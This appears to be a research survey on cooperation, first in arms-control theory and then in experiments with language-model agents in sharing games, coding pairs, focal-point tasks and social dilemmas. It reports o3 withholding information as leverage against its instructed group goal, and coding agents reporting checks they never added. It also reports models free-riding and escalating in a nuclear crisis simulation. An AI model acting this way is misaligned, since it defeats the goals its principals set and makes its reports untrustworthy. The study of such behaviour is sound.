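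In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a deal to limit arms needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack. A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose state A inspects state B and catches cheating with probability $\tau$. B gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught, so inspection deters it only if $20\tau \ge 30(1-\tau)$, which means $\tau$ must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the deal is worth 50 to A, while attacking is worth $40 + 20\tau$, because inspectors who see more also find more targets. A will then keep the deal only if $\tau$ is at most 0.5, so no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspection helped an attack half as much, attacking would be worth $40 + 10\tau$, and any $\tau$ of 0.6 or more would work.

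Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, an arms control deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would notice the other side's breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

The trade-off matters less for weapons that are hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the building of large warships, which they could track through espionage, but they did not agree to limit their armies or air forces. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would expose its military weaknesses.

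The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending states would have avoided if they could have inspected each other without security risks. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because states refuse inspections intrusive enough to reassure them.

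### What better forecasting would change

Better intelligence gathering can make inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman argue that the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles, became possible once the two sides thought they could monitor each other from outside. More capable states could reach similar deals on weapons that are harder to see, as long as their monitoring detected breaches without also revealing where to strike.

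But the Second World War would probably have happened even if Hitler, Britain and France had understood each other better, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when they could have won more easily. If Hitler had understood them, he might have found a way to fight on better terms. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army put the chance of winning at one half and its navy expected to lose half its forces. It attacked partly because its military position was getting worse, and a more accurate forecast of that decline would have given it no reason to wait.

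Better intelligence about where a rival is vulnerable can also make attacking more attractive. In the earlier first-strike example, an even split was safe only if the attacker's chance of winning was at most 60 percent. If both states learn to find each other's hidden missiles, and this raises the attacker's chance from 55 to 65 percent, the split is no longer safe. Both states would be safer if neither could find the other's missiles.

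## Experiments with AI agents that share a goal

Agents that share a goal and can talk freely should benefit most from better reasoning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with eight language models in a game where players lose nothing by helping others.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two open tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory lists who holds each piece, and agents keep the pieces they send. All ten agents receive the same instruction to cooperate and maximize the whole group's revenue.

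A simple program requests every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for and submits tasks immediately. It can finish two tasks per agent every two rounds, or about 200 in total. Yadav and colleagues use its measured average, 204, as the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, while o3, a more capable model, reached only 17 percent.

### Unwilling or unable?

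A group can score badly because its members don't share or because they are bad at asking for pieces and submitting tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, so the models only had to answer them and submit tasks. A low score there should point to unwillingness to share. In the other version, software answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks, and a low score should point to incompetence.

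The researchers also tried two fixes. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit at once. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earns. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | No help | Requests automated | Replies automated | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
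| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. It came close to the maximum when software answered its requests, and the bonus nearly tripled its output. About 39 percent of the private thoughts it wrote before acting mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such thoughts. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that these thoughts may rationalize a choice rather than cause it.

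Sending a piece earned the sender no revenue, so a selfish agent had no direct reason to help or to refuse, though it might have held out for something in return. An agent that wanted to maximize the group's revenue would have sent the piece. So o3 seems not to have adopted the goal it was given, and the experiment was a game of common interest only in its instructions. The bonus gave o3 a selfish reason to share, so any sharing it prompted doesn't show that o3 came to care about the group.

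The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software took over making requests, which should have made its job easier. Yadav and colleagues treat this as withholding. But o3-mini still answered about 77 percent of requests, down from 95 percent, while the share of ready tasks that it submitted fell from 95 to 61 percent. Not submitting ready tasks loses the agent its own revenue, so unwillingness to help others can't be the whole explanation. The number of messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23, and the extra requests may have overwhelmed it. Language about withholding appeared in only 0.1 percent of its thoughts, but the task totals listed with that figure don't match the main results, so it may describe different runs.

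Some of o3's failure could have the same cause. It submitted only 43 percent of its ready tasks when software sent the requests, but all of them when software answered the requests.

The fixes also don't clearly separate unwillingness from inability. Yadav and colleagues classify GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the protocol, which told it what to do, than from the bonus. It may have been willing to help but unsure what "cooperate" required. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did badly even when every request got an answer, gained little from the protocol.

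### Do more capable models cooperate less?

The study's title suggests a possible link between a model's capability and the number of tasks completed, but its data show no clear link in either direction. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between this rating and the number of tasks completed was 0.16 (*p* = 0.71). With only eight models, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

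OpenAI's o3 did worse than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model's maker seems to predict its results better than its capability does. When software sent the requests, the four OpenAI models reached between 15 and 30 percent of the ceiling, and the four from other companies reached between 70 and 99 percent. Differences in training could explain this, but four models on each side is a small sample, and some models may have handled the extra messages less well.

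### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more realistic work, with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents each added a feature to their own copy of the same code. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's changes. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features, having checked beforehand that the features could work together. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

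| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Share of success kept, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 68% |

Models that were better at coding solved more tasks in pairs, but they did not lose a smaller share of the success they had when working alone. The weakest model kept the largest share, perhaps because its success rate alone was already so low. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

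Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the number of tasks they completed. They were better at agreeing who would edit which lines than at agreeing what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find their causes:

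- In 42 percent, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

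The agents gained nothing by breaking their promises, so the breaches are not commitment problems in the earlier sense. They are more like the lapses of the lower scorers at Warwick, who often defected right after a successful round. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the first kind of failure by teaching models to distrust claims they can't check. An agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code has to trust what the partner says is in it.

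### Newer coding agents

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the CooperBench tasks as broken, so the original scores probably understate what the agents could do. The comparison between single agents and pairs may not change much, since an unsolvable task lowers both scores.

Du and colleagues built a system in which agents propose rules for working together and software applies the rules they adopt. A rule might require a review before an agent changes code that others depend on. With the same model throughout, a single agent solved 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using the full system solved 28. The gain over the ordinary pair is large, but the two-task lead over the single agent is weak evidence of an improvement. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared equivalent setups on customer-service tasks and found differences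 of up to 18 percentage points between runs. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported gains too small to distinguish from this variation.

Du and colleagues also tested whether agents need software to apply the rules or only need to know them. New agents with no memory of earlier work produced software that behaved correctly 25 percent of the time. This rose to 35 percent when they could read rules that earlier agents had developed, and to 41 percent when software also applied those rules. The agents had no reason to cheat, so the software that applied the rules probably helped by keeping them from forgetting or skipping a step.

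Claude Opus 4.8 still had difficulty coordinating, though it is newer than the models in the original CooperBench experiment. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents compatible requests from different developers, but the requests often called for changes to the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants it in descending order. Each agent can satisfy its own developer by rewriting the same line, but the two new lines won't work together.

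In tasks of this type, a single copy of Opus 4.8 that knew both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time, while two copies working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded only 16 percent. In tasks where the agents changed different parts of the code that had to fit together, success fell from 86 to 57 percent. Three open-weight models, whose parameters are public, lost slightly less on average, falling from 60 to 19 percent on the first type of task and from 72 to 53 percent on the second.

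Telling two agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but then read messages too late or failed to follow a design they had agreed on. Having them work in turns raised the success rate to around half, since the second agent could see what the first had done, but this would be impractical with a hundred agents waiting for one another.

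### Coordinating without messages

When agents can't talk, they need to find the same focal point. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people on questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 participants each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants simply picked an option, while others tried to choose the same option as an unseen partner. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$ out of $m$ options, the score is

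$$m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5. If six of ten players choose one of the five options and four choose another, the score is 5 × (30 + 12)/90, or about 2.3.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
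|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On the matching tasks, models from one family did about as well as people or better, but they already gave similar answers when nobody had asked them to match. Trying to match raised people's scores by 0.73 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.98 on the Nottingham questions, compared with at most 0.29 for either model family. The models seem to have matched mainly because they were alike, while people changed their choices to suit a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

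The models' mistakes suggest that they lacked a shared sense of what stands out. When asked to match a partner's choice from five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. The models chose Saturday night almost every time when the researchers told them to choose as a person from Nottingham would, so a hint about which knowledge to use was enough.

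That hint did not help with a choice between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to take the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. When told to choose the odd one out, nearly all the models chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They then matched one another about as often as people did, but a model that chose Ontario would still have failed to match a person who chose Florida.

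Larger models coordinated more successfully than smaller ones, but longer reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote a longer argument and still chose the first option.

Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players independently assign each disc on a board to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose points. The researchers paired the models with recorded human choices. Under the basic instructions, the larger gpt-oss model earned about as much as the smaller one (28.5 points on average), but its human partners earned 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners. The larger model raised the combined score by avoiding disputes and did not claim more for itself.

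### Do similar models work better together?

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They first measured how similarly the models internally represented the same texts. The pairs then played several games. In one, a player thinks of a word and gives its first letter and a one-word clue, and the partner tries to guess the word.

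The most similar pairs of models guessed about 66 percent more words than the least similar pairs, in a statistical estimate that adjusts for some models being better players in general. Similar pairs also earned more in two games where the players' interests partly conflict, a public goods game and a game about dividing a dollar.

Similar models often come from the same family or have similar abilities, which could have explained the result. But similarity still predicted cooperation after Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap in the two models' scores on a general knowledge test. It was also the strongest predictor in a separate analysis that included whether the models were identical, came from the same family, divided text into units in the same way or differed in size. The researchers did not assign similarity at random, so other aspects of the models' training could still explain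 part of the effect.

The link was strongest in the early layers, where a model first processes text. Potter and colleagues suggest that similar pairs do better because they share a basic understanding of words, much as Hanabi agents do better with partners that know the same signals. But similar models also produced fewer distinct ideas when they brainstormed stories and poems together.

### Which failures might pass

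Even a very capable agent can't plan around a change it doesn't know about. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) separates this problem from a lack of skill by testing models with and without a plan that described a change they had to adapt to. Without the plan, strong and weak models all failed every time. With it, the strongest models always succeeded, while a small model succeeded 60 percent of the time and otherwise made mistakes such as leaving the work unfinished. Better models will therefore still need a way to learn what other agents are doing, but they should make better use of what they learn.

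That gives some reason to expect fewer ignored messages, forgotten promises and unsubmitted tasks as models improve. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on planning physical tasks, offers similar evidence. Average success fell from 49 percent with two agents to 43 percent with four, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, stayed comparatively stable, while one small model's success fell by more than half. However, Opus 4.8's performance still dropped so much when it worked in parallel on shared code that skill at coordinating may not carry over from one kind of work to another. None of these experiments included newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from them whether the strongest models still have the problem.

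Better reasoning is less likely to fix o3's habit of treating information as something to trade, since it might just make o3 a better bargainer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 show that models can share information readily, but developers have to train them to do so or give them incentives.

Missing conventions are usually easier to supply, but they still matter when agents from different makers meet and can't communicate. Both agents may reason well about which option stands out and still choose differently, as did the people who chose Florida and the models that chose Ontario.

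## Experiments with AI agents whose interests differ

Making AI agents more capable can make them either more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour is harder to learn. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found both effects in 2017, when they trained neural networks on two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. Larger networks fired the beam more often in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation was that larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was using the beam rather than collecting apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

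Language models have read about games like the prisoner's dilemma, so they rarely have to discover either strategy. Differences between models are more likely to come from their goals.

### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other nine were more expensive "frontier" models and faced only the programs, playing each one once per game.

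The models had similar strategic skill. Scores for depth of reasoning, measured in games such as guessing two thirds of the average guess, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06.

The coordination score only counts the rounds in which both players made the same choice, so it does not measure whether the models found good outcomes. Two players who both go for hare in a stag hunt count as coordinated, although they are in the worse equilibrium. The category also includes matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so skilled players match half the time. Even if players always matched in the other five games, the average would be only about 0.92.

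Cooperation varied much more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent with Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

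Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of its cooperation, but did not test this formally. In the published averages, developers account for about 40 percent of the variation among the 25 models, but sorting the models into seven groups at random would account for about 25 percent on average. Dividing them into only two groups, frontier models and others, accounts for about 36 percent. The frontier models cooperated 55 percent of the time on average and the others 30 percent. More capable models may therefore cooperate more, but the two groups also faced different opponents.

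### The last round

Players who know which round is last have an incentive to defect, and the models responded to this in three ways. The table shows how often one model for each response cooperated, and what the pure form of its strategy would earn in ten rounds against tit-for-tat with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Pure form of the strategy | It earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
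|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | Return cooperation to the end | 30 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | Return cooperation, then defect in round 10 | 32 | 27 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | Always defect | 14 | 9 |

GPT-5 Nano plays the textbook equilibrium for a game with a known end, but against tit-for-tat this earns less than half of what it could. Gemini 3 Pro plays the best reply to tit-for-tat. Two players using Gemini 3 Pro's strategy against each other would earn 28 each, and either could raise its total to 30 by also defecting in round 9. That is the first step of the backward reasoning that leads both players to defect in every round.

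Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 percent of rounds after its opponent cooperated, but in only 4.5 percent after a defection. Its overall rate of 57 percent in round 10 therefore depends heavily on how many of its scripted opponents were still cooperating. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a terminal value for this model, but acknowledges that the model may just not be inclined to reason backward from the last round. Better reasoning in a more capable model need not change a terminal value, but it could lead a model that had overlooked the gain from defecting in the last round to notice it and defect.

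### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Some developers train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared such models with standard ones in one-shot games. In the public goods game, the researchers doubled the contributions of four players and divided the total equally, so each unit returned only half a unit to its contributor. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

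| Standard model and reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

GPT-4o also cooperated less in the public goods game when it had to reason step by step. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models tended to free ride. Li and Shirado compare this to Rand's theory of intuitive cooperation, but later experiments with people gave that theory little support.

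In a ten-round version, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. But Li and Shirado told the models in advance only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would repeat. The result therefore does not show how o1 would play if it were told that its partners could punish it later.

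Reasoning models cooperate far more when they know the game is repeated and their partner returns cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. "Generous" partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient towards defection. "Extortionate" partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason at length before answering, cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones.

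De Melo and colleagues also tried a "harmony game", in which a player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The three reasoning models always cooperated. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, and often explained their defections as matching a partner who had defected.

These results suggest that reasoning moves models towards whatever the payoffs reward. That is defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating for most of a long game with a partner who reciprocates, and always cooperating in the harmony game. This explanation also fits Affonso's finding that reasoning had no consistent effect in repeated games against varied opponents. Turning on extended thinking changed cooperation from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DeepSeek-R1 cooperated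 slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

The main exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept cooperating in one-shot games however long it thought. Last-round behaviour was also mixed. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, the last round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, although defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. The study by de Melo and colleagues also compares different generations of models, which differ in training and size as well as reasoning. The newer models still did better in the harmony game when the researchers reduced their thinking, so some of the improvement may come from training.

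These experiments are also hard to treat as capability tests because reasoning may change a model's goal. Points are useless to a language model, and a prompt that lists payoffs may leave unclear whether the model should maximize its own points or the group's. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps and then followed them, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Its original answer may have reflected a different goal rather than worse reasoning.

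### Contributing out of habit

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating a goal. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool, each contributing 0, 2 or 4 per round. If they fall short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. Reaching the target with equal contributions leaves each player with 20, while contributing nothing leaves each with $40(1-p)$ on average. The group should therefore reach the target only if $p$ is above one half.

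With the basic prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing benefited nobody. Replacing the prompt's moral language with neutral wording made little difference. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the only thing that mattered to the player was its own final cash payoff. The table shows average contributions out of 40.

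| Model | No risk, basic prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Three models stopped most of their pointless contributions once they had a clear goal, so they had not made them because they failed to see that the money was wasted. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high. Claude and Gemini still paid 20 units to avoid a 10 percent risk. An extremely cautious player might do this, since missing the target could leave it with nothing.

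When asked separately under the basic prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two strategies paid more on average at each level of risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may calculate when asked a question but follow a habit when asked to act. If so, a model can have the reasoning skill that the capability test assumes without using it.

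When players habitually contribute only an equal share, a small shortfall by one of them also makes the group miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. In a typical failure, the Gemini players contributed 100 units in total and Qwen contributed 18, leaving the pool 2 short. With a 90 percent risk of losing what it had left, Qwen could then expect to keep 2.2 units, instead of the 20 it would have kept by contributing the last 2. Its partners could expect to keep slightly less than Qwen, at 2 units each.

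### Which agents spread?

Users may copy whichever AI agents earn the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their games. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, because players compared earnings only within the group, where Qwen had earned more than its partners. At 90 percent risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the researchers picked models at random.

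In a population of 30 with random groups of six, players could also copy members of more successful groups. Imitation then favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, even in populations as small as seven or eight. At 10 percent risk, Qwen did best in both populations.

A larger population helped in that simulation, but larger groups within a population can make cooperation harder. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs. Some prompts called for collective strategies, using words such as "altruistic", and others called for selfish ones. In a simulated population of 512, users tended to copy the model and type of instruction that earned more. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total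 to 100 for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

Part of the reason is that contributors get less back in a large group. In the public goods game, each unit contributed returns $2/n$ to its contributor in a group of $n$. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 per unit in a group of four but about 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users choose collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four will contain only such users, and others may copy its success. A group of 64 will almost never contain only such users.

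Cooperative strategies did much better in Zúñiga Bolívar's (2026) study of two-player games. Four models, each prompted in three ways, wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma lasting 1,000 rounds, and simulated populations of 12 gradually adopted the more successful types. When the three types started out equally common, cooperative strategies took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly came first in the other two.

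Even under bad conditions, aggression had no general advantage. In one test, eight of the 12 players started aggressive and each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by accident. Aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. They would have taken over in 67 percent by chance alone, and only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded that.

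Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains why these results differ from those of Willis and colleagues. Another possible reason is that it is hard to punish one free rider in a large group without hurting everyone else. Players in the Willis games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single anyone out.

In the two-player study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies at first earned 61 percent as much as its cooperative ones. After the model criticized and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91 percent as much. Without accidental moves, they also took over from an initial majority in 59 percent of runs, up from 12 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar treats this as a warning that better strategies could make aggression more viable.

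But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive than their name implies. Their average payoff against each other rose from 1.0, the payoff for constant mutual defection, to 2.4, not far below the 3 for constant mutual cooperation. More careful planning seems to have led Claude's aggressive agents to avoid fighting each other for 1,000 rounds. The gain was much smaller for the other three models.

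### Bargaining and crises

The bargaining games in Affonso's study posed little difficulty. When the 16 cheaper models played one another, their average demands fell between 32 and 51 percent of the amount at stake, so two typical demands could both be met. How much a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded. An even split is an obvious solution when both players are in the same position, so these games are poor tests of the disagreements about fairness described earlier.

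In 2021, Julian Stastny and colleagues studied such disagreements in games resembling Bach or Stravinsky, using agents that learned by trial and error. The agents could learn to cooperate when both followed the same standard of fairness, but often failed when their standards differed. Agents that could switch between standards did better, though this flexibility also made them easier to exploit.

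In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models answered threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose to accommodate its opponent fully, even when losing. This resembles the bargaining failures in the theory, where a credible threat does not settle who should give way. But the crisis was fictional, and the models may have been imitating stories about nuclear crises, which tend to dwell on leaders who refuse to back down.

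### Prompts, textbooks and points

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units, and groups that had almost always failed began to reach the target. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash never cooperated in the last round of the study's games. But when de Melo and colleagues used a cover story about choosing projects, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners who had a good reputation. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and stated goals but did not do so on a large scale.

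The models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games. Li and Shirado did not disclose that their game would repeat, partly because a model might have learned from the research literature that cooperation is the recommended strategy. The basic prompt in the collective-risk experiment named the type of game. A model that recognizes a prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook case for defecting or the popular advice to play tit-for-tat, and we can't infer from either response what it would do in a dispute that nobody has labelled as a game.

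These games also mostly leave out some features of real disputes. In the prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments, every player saw the full payoffs, so nobody had to guess how much a rival stood to lose. The models also could not sign an enforceable contract or prove what they would do in the last round. A model that could do so might have kept GPT-5.2 cooperating to the end.

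## AI delegates acting for people with conflicting interests

An AI delegate can be perfectly loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, and still get that person a bad result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each passenger's payoff is the same as their car's.

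| Routes | Passenger A | Passenger B |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3 | 3 |
| A takes the autobahn, B the beach road | 6 | 2 |
| A takes the beach road, B the autobahn | 2 | 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0 | 0 |

Each car does better for its passenger by taking the autobahn, whatever the other car does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin to decide which one took the autobahn, each passenger would get 4 on average. But the car that lost the toss could get its passenger 1 more by taking the autobahn anyway, and a loyal car would do so. The passengers would have the same problem if they were driving.

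### What loyalty and skill leave unsolved

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1, to separate the ways in which delegation can go wrong.

| Measure | What it captures | Loss when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's | A car takes the autobahn although its passenger wanted the sea view |
| Individual capability | How much of the attainable payoff a delegate gets, given what the others do | A car misjudges the traffic and picks the worse road |
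| Collective alignment | How similar the parties' preferences are to one another | No outcome gives both passengers 6, and the best average is 4 |
| Collective capability | How close the delegates come to the best total available | The passengers average 3 instead of 4 |

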